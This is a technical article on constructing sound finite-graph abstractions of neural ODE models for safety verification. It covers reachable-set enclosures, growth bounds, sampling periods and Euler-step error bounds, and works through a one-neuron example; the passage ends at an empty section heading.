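# Sound finite abstractions of neural ODE dynamics models

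## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and finite abstractions

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, models how a state changes over time, using a trained neural network to compute the rate of change. The state is a list of numbers, such as the position and heading of an aircraft on a taxiway. Predicting a later state means solving the differential equation from the current one. A proof that the model never enters a dangerous region must cover infinitely many starting states and every instant that follows. A finite abstraction reduces this problem to searching a finite graph, whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges show which regions can lead to which. If the graph includes everything the model can do, a safety proof for the graph also holds for the model.

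Several tools compute where the solutions of a neural ODE can go, and control theorists have long built finite graphs from computations of that kind. No published work seems to have carried out the whole process, from computing reachable sets to building the graph, for a trained neural ODE. The construction has to combine results from both literatures, and a proof can fail at the step that combines them.

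### The vector field, the flow and the solver

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at the model from the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k)).

With more layers and smaller corrections the sequence of states approaches a curve, and in the limit f gives the speed and direction in which the state is moving. For a model whose rule does not change with time, the equation is

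dx/dt = f(x).

The function f is the vector field. It attaches an arrow to every state, and a solution is a curve that follows the arrows.

Some neural ODEs replace a stack of layers in an image classifier. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) explains that in these models the designer fixes the integration time before training, typically at 1, and only the final state matters. A neural ODE that models a physical process has no preset end time, and its user cares about the whole time interval.

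A neural network can also model a process in discrete steps. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, study models of the form x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)), where Φ is the trained network and u is an external input. Computing the next state takes one evaluation of Φ, which is a finite sequence of multiplications, additions and activation functions, and a verifier can apply the same sequence to a whole set of states. A neural ODE does not provide such a sequence for the state at time t. Evaluating f is a finite computation, but the state is x(0) plus the integral of f along the solution, which is not known in advance.

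The flow φ(t, x) is the exact state that the model reaches from x after time t. Because f does not depend on time, flowing for time s and then for time t is the same as flowing once for time s + t. A graph that describes one period can therefore be reused for every later period.

For most trained networks, nobody can write the flow as a formula, so a program called a solver approximates it in finitely many steps. Each step advances time by the step size, h. Euler's method follows the arrow at the current state for one step, so x becomes x + h·f(x). Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f at several points within the step and move along a weighted average of the arrows, and the higher-order ones gain accuracy much faster than Euler's method as h shrinks. Adaptive solvers compute each step by two methods of different order, estimate the error from the difference between the results, and lengthen or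 shorten h accordingly. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* that an adaptive solver's sequence of steps therefore depends on the exact input.

### What a Lipschitz vector field guarantees

A vector field f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y, so the vectors at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Chen and colleagues note that a network with finite weights and activation functions such as tanh or ReLU meets this condition, and that Picard's theorem then gives exactly one solution from each starting state. Two different solutions can never pass through the same state at the same time, because they would then have to agree at all earlier and later times.

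The solution also depends continuously on where it starts. The standard estimate is

‖φ(t, x) − φ(t, y)‖ ≤ e^(Lt) ‖x − y‖.

For L = 5 and t = 2, the factor is about 22,000. The estimate is enough to prove continuity, but used alone, its bounds on where a set of states can go would be too wide to be useful, which is one reason the tools need more refined methods.

Running the model backwards means following the field −f, which has the same Lipschitz constant. Each map φ(t, ·) is therefore a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. It carries the boundary of a set onto the boundary of its image. If a state is in the interior of a set A, a small ball around it also lies in A. The flow carries that ball to an open region around the new state, inside the image of A, so the new state is interior too. The same argument for the backward flow shows that no boundary state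 can end up in the interior.

Discrete networks need not have this boundary property. Two ReLU units are enough to compute |x|, which folds the interval [−1, 1] onto [0, 1], so the end point 0 of the image comes from the middle of the original interval. In *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) give a tanh network with seven hidden neurons that fails in a similar way. Where the property holds, they propagate only the boundary of the input set. In one two-dimensional example, this meant treating 400 pieces of boundary instead of 10,000 pieces for the whole square. They first had to show that the network in that example, an ordinary one, was invertible, whereas the exact flow of a neural ODE is invertible by construction.

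This saving requires an extra step when building a graph, because the image of a set can contain a small region without the image's boundary touching it. A graph that records only the regions the boundary touches would then lack an edge, so the builder has to add the regions in the interior afterwards.

### Reachable sets, tubes and flowpipes

Verification starts from a set X of initial states instead of a single one. The reachable set at time t is the set of all φ(t, x) with x in X. The reachable tube over an interval [0, T] is the union of the reachable sets at all times in the interval. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) defines both this way for neural ODEs, and the definitions agree with those for differential equations in general.

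In most cases, neither set can be computed exactly. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, a review by Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), reports that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true one. Most of them work forward through time, which Althoff and colleagues liken to solving the differential equation with sets in place of numbers. The result is a flowpipe, a chain of enclosures, one per time interval, that together contain the reachable tube.

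As a one-dimensional example, let f(x) = −x, which a single linear layer can represent, and let the starting states be the interval from 3 up to but not including 4. After a time of ln 2, about 0.69, the flow has halved every state, so the reachable set runs from 1.5 up to but not including 2. The reachable tube runs from 1.5 up to but not including 4, since the solutions pass through everything in between. A flowpipe with two pieces could use the interval [2.1, 4] for the first half of the time and [1.5, 2.9] for the second.

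Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call their method sound and incomplete. The enclosure it computes contains the endpoint of every solution that starts in the input set, but it may also contain states that no such solution reaches. If an enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe region, none of these solutions ends there. If it does overlap, the model may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too wide.

### Cells, transitions and soundness

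A flowpipe covers a limited period of time. To reason about all future times, one can divide the state space into finitely many cells and analyze a finite graph of transitions between them. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes this as splitting the state space into regions, each represented by one state of a finite-state machine. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015), the cells are boxes, and over-approximations of the states attainable from each box determine the transitions.

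The sampling period τ is the length of time that one transition represents. It need not equal the solver's step size, and a tool may take many small steps within one period. A transition from cell C to cell D means that the model may be in D one period after being in C. The graph is sound at the sampling times if it has a transition from C to D whenever some state x in C has φ(τ, x) in D. The region outside the grid needs its own cell, because otherwise solutions could leave the grid without the graph recording it.

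If a search of a sound graph finds no path from any starting cell to an unsafe cell, then a solution of the model that begins in a starting cell is never in an unsafe cell at a sampling time, however long it runs. The cells it occupies at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on form a path in the graph, because a sound graph has an edge from each of these cells to the next. The search ends after finitely many steps because the graph has finitely many cells.

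The converse fails for two reasons. First, a wide enclosure may intersect a cell that the true reachable set does not, which adds a spurious transition, an edge that no solution follows. Second, even with exact reachable sets, the graph does not record where in a cell the state is. One solution may enter a cell on the left and leave it safely, while another starts on the right of the same cell and enters the unsafe region. The graph joins the two into a path that no single solution takes. Smaller cells reduce both effects, but halving the side of every box in n dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. Reissig and colleagues mention abstractions with millions of states and billions of transitions.

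Whether an abstraction is sound depends on the property being proved. If a state stays in a cell for a few steps, the abstraction gives that cell a transition to itself, which allows it to stay there forever even if the model cannot. Yang and colleagues delete some of these self-transitions based on sampled trajectories. This doesn't change which cells the search can reach, so a proof that the model avoids an unsafe cell remains valid. But a proof that the model must eventually leave the cell would not be reliable, because it would depend on the samples. Soundness also concerns only the model, not whether the trained network matches the aircraft, which Althoff and colleagues study as conformance.

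The closest published work to a full construction is *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, in which ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) study a taxiing aircraft. Its steering responds continuously to a neural network, so the network appears in the right-hand side of a differential equation. In each cell, they replace the network with a linear function plus an error interval. They then run CORA, a reachability library, for one time step and draw an edge to every cell that the result touches. Because the output is a graph, their safety argument covers unlimited time. The argument depends on the error intervals being wide enough, and they report that existing network verifiers ran into bottlenecks on the queries needed to check this. Their vector field is partly known physics, whereas in a neural ODE the network is the entire field.

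### The exact flow or the solver's output

The definitions so far refer to the flow, but a deployed neural ODE predicts by running a solver, and one can be safe when the other is not. Suppose f(x) = −10x, the initial state is 1, and every state beyond 2 in absolute value is unsafe. The flow shrinks towards 0 and is always safe, but Euler's method with h = 0.25 multiplies the state by −1.5 at each step and reaches an unsafe 2.25 at the second step. The solver can also miss an unsafe state that the flow reaches. With f(x) = x, the same initial state and a limit of 2.5, the flow reaches 2.72 at time 1, while a single Euler step of length 1 reaches only 2.

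In trained models, too, the solver's output can differ from the exact flow. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained neural ODEs with various step sizes and tested them with other solvers. On a synthetic task about a particle in a potential landscape, training with a step of 1/256 gave smooth trajectories, while a step of 1/8 gave trajectories that crossed, which exact solutions cannot do. Models trained with overly coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more exact solver. Below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, changing the solver made no difference as long as the new one was at least as accurate. The experiments concern classifiers, so they do not show how often dynamics models have this problem. But it arises because training scores the solver's output rather than the exact flow, so a dynamics model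 trained through a coarse solver can have it too.

Every safety proof therefore has to be checked for whether it is about the exact flow or the solver's output. Most tools for neural ODEs take the flow as the model, but Zeqiri and colleagues verify what a particular solver computes. A proof about one applies to the other only when combined with a bound on the distance between them.

Once that choice is made, a proof can still fail in four places. The most obvious is integration error. If the model is the flow and an ordinary solver computes the transitions, the true end state may lie in a cell next to the computed one. Setting an error tolerance does not fix this, because the tolerance controls only an estimate of the error, without bounding the error itself. Validated integration solves the problem by carrying a proven error bound through every step.

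The graph can also miss what happens between samples. In the example with f(x) = −x, if the line is divided into cells of width 1 and τ is ln 2, every state between 3 and 4 lands between 1 and 2, so the graph has a transition that skips the cell from 2 to 3. If that cell is unsafe, a search from the cell from 3 to 4 finds no path to it, even though every solution starting there passes through it. The graph is sound only at the sampling times, and covering the times between them requires the reachable tube.

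Rounding errors can also make the abstraction unsound, though they are a smaller problem. Computers store most numbers to about sixteen significant digits, and an upper bound that is rounded down can fall below the true value. If an enclosure ends very close to a cell's border, the last digit can determine whether the abstraction includes a transition. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding prevents this if the tool uses it for every operation.

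The last threat to soundness is a guarantee that is only statistical. Some methods sample trajectories at random and return a set that contains all solutions only with a probability chosen by the user. Sayed and colleagues consider such guarantees unsuitable for safety-critical systems, and the problem is worse for a graph, which needs one enclosure per cell. With 10,000 cells and 99 per cent confidence for each, the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, gives no guarantee for the whole graph. For that bound to give 99 per cent confidence in the whole graph, each cell may fail with a probability of at most one in a million.

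## How a flowpipe becomes transitions between cells

The construction starts from a vector field f and a bounded domain D, a box in the state space that holds every state of interest. It has five steps:

1. Divide D into finitely many closed boxes C₁, …, C_N, the cells. Neighbours share a boundary, and there are no gaps.
2. Choose a sampling period τ.
3. For each cell Cᵢ, run a reachability tool for time τ. Keep the enclosure Rᵢ of the reachable set at time τ, so that φ(τ, x) lies in Rᵢ for every x in Cᵢ.
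4. Add an edge from Cᵢ to every cell that Rᵢ meets, including Cᵢ itself if Rᵢ meets it.
5. Add one extra node, "outside", for all states beyond D. Give Cᵢ an edge to it unless Rᵢ lies wholly inside D.

The rule in step 4 comes from control theory. Reissig and colleagues prove that a graph whose nodes are cells must have all of these edges to satisfy the relation they require between the graph and the sampled system. They leave the choice of tool in step 3 open. Yang and colleagues apply the same rule to networks that predict in discrete steps. Applying it to a trained neural ODE requires replacing only the tool in step 3, but that combination is assembled here from published parts.

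Before searching the graph, one marks a cell as unsafe if any part of it overlaps the unsafe set. A cell should count as part of a goal region only if it lies entirely inside, which is the rule Reissig and colleagues use for the target in their vehicle example.

The outside node must also count as unsafe. A solution that leaves D may come back anywhere, so a safe outside node would need an edge to every cell, and the search would then reach the whole grid. If solutions leave D, enlarging it is usually better than treating the outside node as safe. An angle that can grow without limit doesn't need a large domain if f repeats after a full turn, because the cells can wrap around, as Reissig and colleagues show. A trained network repeats in this way only if its designer builds that in, for instance by using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs.

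### Soundness, one period at a time

The claim is that, for every k, if a solution x(t) begins in a starting cell and is in D at every sampling time before kτ, then the graph has a path of k edges from that cell to a node containing x(kτ).

For k = 0, the path is the starting cell alone. Suppose a path of k edges ends in a cell Cᵢ that contains x(kτ). Since f does not depend on time, the state one period later is φ(τ, x(kτ)), which lies in Rᵢ because Rᵢ covers the images of all states in Cᵢ. If the new state is in D, some cell Cⱼ contains it, so Rᵢ and Cⱼ intersect and step 4 added the edge from Cᵢ to Cⱼ. If the new state is outside D, then Rᵢ is not contained in D, so step 5 added the edge to the outside node. Either way, the path grows by one edge, which completes the induction.

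A search that reaches neither an unsafe cell nor the outside node therefore proves safety at all sampling times. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li, Liu and Ozay, 2015) uses the same argument for systems with a controller. The argument transfers properties that every behaviour must have from the abstraction to the system. Chutinan and Krogh (2001) call these universal specifications in *Verification of infinite-state dynamic systems using approximate quotient transition systems*. But a path to a goal cell does not prove that any solution reaches the goal, because some of the path's edges may be spurious.

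The proof assumes that each solution exists for a whole period, which the Lipschitz bound of a tanh or ReLU network guarantees.

### A model with one neuron

The smallest useful example is

dx/dt = −tanh x,

a network with a single tanh neuron, an output weight of −1 and no biases. Its flow has a formula. By the chain rule, sinh x changes at the rate cosh x · (−tanh x) = −sinh x, so it decays exponentially:

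sinh x(t) = e^(−t) sinh x(0).

Every solution that starts away from 0 moves towards 0 without reaching it. One Euler step of length 1 from the state 1 gives 0.24, whereas the true value is 0.42.

Let D be [−2, 2], divided into sixteen cells of width 0.25, and let τ be 1. In one dimension, solutions keep their order, so the endpoints of a cell map to the endpoints of its image. For the cell [1, 1.25], the formula gives the image [0.4199, 0.5596]. This image overlaps the cells [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75], so [1, 1.25] has a transition to each of them.

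Repeating the calculation for each new cell reached completes the search. The cell [0.5, 0.75] has edges to [0.25, 0.5] and [0, 0.25], and [0.25, 0.5] has an edge only to [0, 0.25]. The image of [0, 0.25] is [0, 0.0928], so this cell has an edge to itself. It also has an edge to [−0.25, 0], since both cells contain the state 0. By symmetry, [−0.25, 0] has edges only to itself and [0, 0.25]. The search stops after five cells and proves that no solution starting between 1 and 1.25 is above 1.25 or below −0.25 at any whole number of time units. The outside node has no incoming edges.

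### Enclosing a cell when the flow has no formula

A larger network has no such formula, and step 3 needs a bound. Reissig and colleagues use what they call a growth bound. They follow the solution from the centre c of the cell for one period and put a box around its end state, large enough to hold the end states of all other solutions from the cell. If r lists the cell's half-widths, the half-widths of the new box are

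r′ = e^(Lτ) r.

Here L is a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are upper bounds on |∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ| and whose diagonal entries are upper bounds on ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ itself, which can be negative. The bounds must hold over a convex region containing every solution from the cell for the whole period, so one has to compute a rough enclosure of the reachable tube before computing L. Interval arithmetic on the network's derivatives can then supply the entries.

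In the example, keeping the sign removes two spurious transitions. The slope of −tanh x is −1/cosh² x, which lies between −1 and 0, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. With L = 1, the half-width grows from 0.125 to 0.34. The centre moves from 1.125 to 0.4873, so the enclosure is [0.15, 0.83], which meets four cells, although solutions from this cell reach only two of them. These solutions stay between 0.4199 and 1.25 during the period, where the slope never exceeds −0.28. With L = −0.28, the half-width shrinks to 0.094, and the enclosure [0.39, 0.58] meets only the two correct cells.

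One can also remove the spurious edges without better slopes. Reissig and colleagues suggest covering a cell with smaller boxes, enclosing the image of each and taking the union, while the grid stays the same. Splitting [1, 1.25] in half and keeping the crude value L = 1 gives the enclosures [0.28, 0.62] and [0.35, 0.69], both of which avoid the two spurious cells. This requires one more reachability computation but no additional nodes.

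Reissig and colleagues state this growth bound for continuously differentiable vector fields, which include tanh networks but not ReLU networks. However, the lemma behind it requires only that f be continuous and that L bound the differences of f between states under the same sign convention. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so bounding the slopes of all its pieces in the region gives a suitable L.

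Even a moderately loose bound can make a graph useless. In one path-planning example, a vehicle moves through a maze, and its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. The grid has 91,035 bounded cells, and there are 49 possible control inputs. Computing a separate growth bound for each input gives about 37.3 million transitions. A single bound valid for all the inputs gives 43.3 million, only 16 per cent more, but the synthesis algorithm then finds no controller that completes the task. For a neural ODE without inputs, the corresponding choice is whether to bound the slopes once for the whole domain or separately for each cell.

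Li and colleagues account for other errors, namely measurement errors and delays in a control loop, by adding margins to the transition rule. They enlarge the starting cell before computing its reachable set, enlarge each candidate target cell, and add an edge if the reachable set meets the enlarged target. The same rule can account for a proven bound on the error in a computed end state. If the error is at most ε, enlarging every target cell by ε keeps every edge that the exact image would produce. In the example, the exact image is 0.1699 away from the nearest cell that it does not meet, so an ε of 0.16 would add no edges. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes margins from the sets that arise when synthesizing a controller for a particular property, and proves that they exceed an earlier margin based on the abstraction alone. Its systems run in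 discrete time, so its results do not cover motion between samples.

### States on a shared boundary

With closed cells, a state on a common boundary belongs to two cells, or to more at a corner. Reissig and colleagues require an edge to every cell that contains a possible next state, because a sensor may report any of the cells that share a boundary state, and the controller has to work whichever one is reported. A safety proof for a model without a controller could use an edge to just one of these cells. The induction requires only some path whose cells contain the solution, and if the boundary state is unsafe, every closed cell containing it counts as unsafe.

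Adding all the edges is still the easier rule to implement correctly. The test is a pair of inequalities for each coordinate. If a target cell extends from a′ to b′, it gets an edge when

a′ − r′ ≤ φ(τ, c) ≤ b′ + r′.

The test for whether an enclosure overlaps a cell must compare their endpoints with ≤. Suppose the cells are half-open, so that the state 0.5 belongs only to the cell [0.5, 0.75), and an enclosure ends exactly at 0.5. A test with < would then omit the only transition that covers this state.

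Together, the starting cells only have to cover the starting set, so a neighbour that touches the set just along a boundary can be left out if another starting cell contains the same boundary states. This is why the search in the example could begin from [1, 1.25] alone.

### Vector fields that depend on time

If the network takes time as an input, the equation becomes dx/dt = f(t, x), and the state after one period depends on when the period begins. The induction then fails because it uses the same enclosure Rᵢ in every period.

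One repair is to give the graph a separate layer of cells for each time step, with edges from the cells at time kτ to those at time (k+1)τ. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) computes enclosures that suit this graph, since each holds only for a stated time interval. The graph is finite only up to a fixed end time, unless f is periodic in time. If τ divides the period of f evenly, edges from the last layer can lead back to the first.

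The alternative is to treat the changing part as a disturbance. Reissig and colleagues allow the rate of change to deviate from f(x) by up to w in each coordinate, at any moment and in any pattern, and add a term to the growth bound:

r′ = e^(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) w ds.

Suppose the example becomes dx/dt = −tanh x + 0.1 sin t, so w = 0.1. With L = −0.28, the new half-width for the cell [1, 1.25] is 0.182, and the enclosure [0.31, 0.67] still meets the same two cells. These edges are valid no matter when the period begins, so one graph again covers unlimited time. The method works well if the time-dependent part is small. If it is large, the layered graph is more accurate, because the enclosures in this method must allow for disturbances that never occur together.

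### What happens between the samples

Suppose the set [0.8, 0.9] is unsafe in the original model with τ = 1. The search from [1, 1.25] never visits the cell [0.75, 1], which contains this set. Yet, as in the earlier example with f(x) = −x, every solution from the starting cell crosses the unsafe set between two samples, as it falls from at least 1 to at most 0.5596.

The same limitation applies to verifiers that, like the tool by Sayed and colleagues, test only whether the state is in a safe set at the end of the integration. Given the starting set [1, 1.25], a final time of 1 and the safe set [0, 0.75], a verdict of "safe" would be correct but would give no information about the crossing.

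The repair is to check the whole flowpipe of each cell Cᵢ from time 0 to τ, which encloses the reachable tube, and to mark Cᵢ as unsafe if any piece of it meets the unsafe set. Any time t falls in a period that begins at some kτ. By the induction, the search has visited a cell containing x(kτ), and that cell's flowpipe contains x(t), so the cell would be marked if x(t) were unsafe. A search that finds no marked cell and no edge to the outside node therefore proves safety at every instant. In the example, the reachable tube from [1, 1.25] is [0.4199, 1.25], which contains the whole unsafe set [0.8, 0.9], so the search correctly fails at the starting cell.

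A solution could also leave D and return within one period. If the unsafe set extends beyond D, or if the bound on f holds only inside D, the cell needs an edge to the outside node if its flowpipe leaves D at any time during the period.

This check requires knowing the unsafe set when the graph is built. If users will ask about several properties later, the builder can instead label each edge with all the cells that the flowpipe touches. The edges from [1, 1.25] then have [0.75, 1] in their labels, so any later search for that cell finds them. Labels are less precise because they record whole cells. For example, the flowpipe from [0.5, 0.75] touches [0.75, 1] only at 0.75, so a search using labels raises an alarm even though no solution from [0.5, 0.75] comes near [0.8, 0.9]. An unordered label also doesn't record which cells the flowpipe reaches first, which matters for properties such as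 passing through one region before another.

Li and colleagues deal with the gap by counting a property as true at a cell only if it holds everywhere within a distance δ of the cell's centre, where δ must be large enough for that neighbourhood to contain the reachable tube. They can then use the sampled path to prove a class of temporal properties of continuous trajectories. For the cell [1, 1.25], whose centre is 1.125, δ has to be about 0.71. The method uses one δ for the whole grid, so it also rules out [0.25, 0.5], whose centre is within 0.71 of the unsafe set, even though all solutions starting in that cell move away from the set. Checking each flowpipe directly avoids these false alarms.

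All of this requires a flowpipe whose pieces cover intervals of time. Some algorithms return sets that are guaranteed to contain the reachable states only at separate instants. Cyranka and colleagues describe their earlier algorithm as unsound in continuous time for this reason. Their later algorithm enlarges each set until it contains the states reached at every time up to the next instant.

### Choosing the sampling period

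A shorter period can close the gap in one dimension. With τ = 0.1, no solution starting in [1, 1.25] moves by more than 0.085 in one period, so none can cross an unsafe set of width 0.1 without being inside it at a sampling time. In two or more dimensions, a solution can cut across the corner of an unsafe region between samples even with a short period.

Short periods can also give a cell a spurious edge to itself. After 0.1 time units, solutions that start in the cell [1, 1.25] lie in [0.93, 1.17], which still overlaps the cell, so the abstraction includes a self-edge. This edge rules out a proof that the state eventually falls below 1, although every solution has left the cell after 0.31 time units. Li and colleagues warn of such spurious self-transitions and favour long durations for this practical reason. Abstractions without a sampling period draw edges wherever solutions cross from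 one region into the next, so they avoid this cause of spurious self-transitions.

The uncertainty also builds up with each edge, because each period starts from a whole cell rather than from the part that solutions can occupy. Ten edges at τ = 0.1 cover one time unit and allow the state to be in any of six cells, from [−0.25, 0] to [1, 1.25], whereas one edge at τ = 1 allows only two.

Long periods cause the opposite problem, because an enclosure based only on the Lipschitz constant L grows by a factor of e^(Lτ) over a period τ. For the cell [1, 1.25], the exact image and the two growth bounds compare as follows.

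| Period τ | Exact image | Enclosure with L = −0.28 | Enclosure with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.93, 1.17], 2 cells | [0.92, 1.17], 2 cells | [0.91, 1.18], 2 cells |
| 0.5 | [0.66, 0.86], 2 cells | [0.65, 0.87], 2 cells | [0.55, 0.97], 2 cells |
| 1 | [0.42, 0.56], 2 cells | [0.39, 0.58], 2 cells | [0.15, 0.83], 4 cells |
| 2 | [0.16, 0.22], 1 cell | [0.11, 0.26], 2 cells | [−0.74, 1.11], 8 cells |

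At τ = 2, the enclosure with L = 1 is so wide that it overlaps [1, 1.25] again, so the abstraction regains the edge from that cell to itself. The exact images shrink here because all solutions of the model move closer together. Where a model's solutions move apart, the exact images grow along with the enclosures, and a better tool cannot prevent that.

A sensible period is therefore just long enough that, for most cells, every solution starting in the cell has left it. With the exact flow, the formula gives a minimum period of 0.26 for [1.75, 2], 0.31 for [1, 1.25] and 0.72 for [0.25, 0.5], where solutions move more slowly. A period of 0.75 removes every self-edge except those of the two cells that contain 0, which must remain because the solution that starts at 0 never leaves. Solutions leave narrower cells sooner, which allows a shorter period and a smaller factor e^(Lτ), but the grid then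 has more cells.

Li and colleagues choose the period separately for each cell and control input, as a multiple of a small base period. They extend it while the reachable set stays within the region where their linear approximation of f is valid, with an upper limit for cells near an equilibrium. The soundness proof still holds if the induction is over edges instead of equal periods, and the flowpipe check still covers every instant in between. The number of edges traversed no longer determines the elapsed time, so checking a property with a deadline also requires the duration of each edge.

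In a pendulum example with cells of width 0.02, this method gives 4 successors for one combination of state and input, while an older method that uses a single bound for the whole domain gives 49. The older method's graph was too imprecise to yield a controller.

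## What an Euler step leaves out, and how to bound it

The transitions of the one-neuron model dx/dt = −tanh x came from a formula for its exact flow, and larger networks have no such formula. One Euler step of length 1 approximates the flow by moving each state x to x − tanh x. This function never decreases, so it maps the cell [1, 1.25] to the interval between the images of its endpoints, [0.2384, 0.4017]. That interval meets the cells [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5]. The true image, [0.4199, 0.5596], meets [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75]. The Euler step therefore adds a spurious edge from [1, 1.25] to [0, 0.25] and misses the real edge to [0.5, 0.75].

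The lost edge is enough to produce a false proof. Suppose the set [0.52, 0.55] is unsafe. The solution that starts at 1.2 is in this set at the first sampling time, after one time unit, when its value is 0.53. A search of the Euler graph from [1, 1.25] never reaches [0.5, 0.75], because all further Euler steps lead closer to 0, so it reports that the model is safe.

This failure occurs even if the computer evaluates the network exactly, with no rounding error. Smaller cells would make it worse because the Euler image and the true image don't overlap. If the cells were narrow enough, the Euler graph would contain none of the true edges that leave this region.

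Shorter steps bring the images closer together but don't by themselves prove that no edge is missing. Two steps of length 0.5 give [0.3439, 0.4867], which still misses the edge to [0.5, 0.75]. With three steps, the upper end reaches 0.5128 and the edge appears, but nothing in the computation shows that three steps are enough.

### The error of one step

An Euler step leaves out how the arrow changes along the true solution. The second derivative of the solution measures that change. By the chain rule, it is

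x″ = −sech²x · x′ = sech²x tanh x,

where sech x is 1/cosh x. Writing u for tanh x turns this into u(1 − u²), which for x at or above 0 is smallest at u = 0, with value 0, and largest at u = 1/√3, with value 2/(3√3), or about 0.3849. Taylor's theorem states that

x(1) = x(0) − tanh x(0) + ½ x″(t*)

for some time t* between 0 and 1. The error of the step therefore lies between 0 and 0.1925. Adding this interval to the Euler image gives [0.2384, 0.5942], which contains the true image and restores the missing edge. The price is the spurious edge to [0, 0.25], which remains.

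A better lower bound on the error removes that edge too. Solutions slow down as they fall, so none drops below its Euler estimate. During the period, all solutions from the cell stay between 0.2384 and 1.25, where x″ is at least 0.2211. The error is therefore at least 0.1105, and the corrected image [0.3489, 0.5942] intersects only the two correct cells. This argument needs a rough enclosure of the reachable tube, but not the exact flow.

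For a general vector field f and a step of length h, the exact statement is

φ(h, x) = x + h f(x) + ∫₀^h (h − s) f′(x(s)) f(x(s)) ds,

where f′ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The product f′f is again the second derivative of the solution, and the weights h − s add up to h²/2. If one coordinate of f′f stays between a and b throughout the reachable tube, the same coordinate of the error lies between ah²/2 and bh²/2. Halving the step divides this bound by four. Keeping more terms of the Taylor series makes the remainder shrink faster still, which is how the interval Taylor tools work.

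A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but its Lipschitz constant L still gives a cruder bound. If the speed ‖f‖ never exceeds F, the state moves by at most Fs in time s, so the velocity f changes by at most LFs, and the error of a step of length h is at most LFh²/2. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses this reasoning for systems with a controller. It adds the error bound to the conditions on a certificate, a function whose values prove that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. In the one-neuron example, L = 1 and F = 0.8483, so the error is at most 0.4242 in either direction, and the resulting enclosure intersects five cells.

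### How errors accumulate

If a tool takes several steps per period, each step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Let eₙ be the distance between the solution and the computed state after n steps, and let M be an upper bound on the size of the second derivative. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, prove that

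eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + hL) eₙ + h²M/2.

The second term is the new error of the step. The first arises because Euler's method uses the arrow at the computed state, which differs from the arrow at the true state by at most Leₙ. Since e₀ = 0, applying the inequality n times gives a geometric series, and 1 + hL ≤ e^(hL) turns its sum into

eₙ ≤ hM (e^(Lt) − 1)/(2L), with t = nh.

This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. For a fixed time t, the bound is proportional to h, because there are t/h steps, each with an error proportional to h². For a fixed h, it grows exponentially with t. In *Global errors of numerical ODE solvers and Lyapunov's theory of stability*, Viswanath (2001) points out that such bounds grow exponentially even for some problems where the actual error grows only linearly.

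The bound is pessimistic because L measures how much two arrows differ, regardless of whether the difference pushes the two states apart or together. In the one-neuron model it always pulls them together. A one-sided constant μ keeps this information. It satisfies

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ μ‖x − y‖²

for all x and y in the region, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the scalar product. If x and y are moving along two solutions, the left side is the rate at which half their squared distance changes. The distance therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(μt), and it shrinks if μ is negative.

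To use μ for the accumulated error, start an exact solution from the computed state. During one step, it separates from the original solution to a distance of at most e^(μh)eₙ. The Euler step from the same state ends within h²M/2 of it, provided that M also covers solutions starting from computed states. Hence

eₙ₊₁ ≤ e^(μh) eₙ + h²M/2.

If μ = 0, the errors add up to at most thM/2. If μ is negative, the flow shrinks old errors as each step adds a new one, so the total stays below h²M/(2(1 − e^(μh))) at all times.

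For solutions that start in [1, 1.25], M is 0.3849, L is 1, and the slope of −tanh x is at most −0.28. With steps of length 0.01, the three bounds are as follows.

| Time t | Using L = 1 | Using μ = 0 | Using μ = −0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.019/10 = 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 42 | 0.019 | 0.0065 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.19 | 0.0069 |

The actual error at time 1 is about 0.0013 for both endpoints of the cell.

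For a graph, errors accumulate only over the steps within one period, because each period starts again from a whole cell. In the example with two half-length steps, each step adds an error of at most 0.0482, and with μ = 0 the total is at most 0.0963. The errors are never negative, because the second derivative is never negative and solutions in one dimension keep their order. The corrected image is [0.3439, 0.5830], which intersects the two correct cells and no others.

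### Computing the one-sided constant

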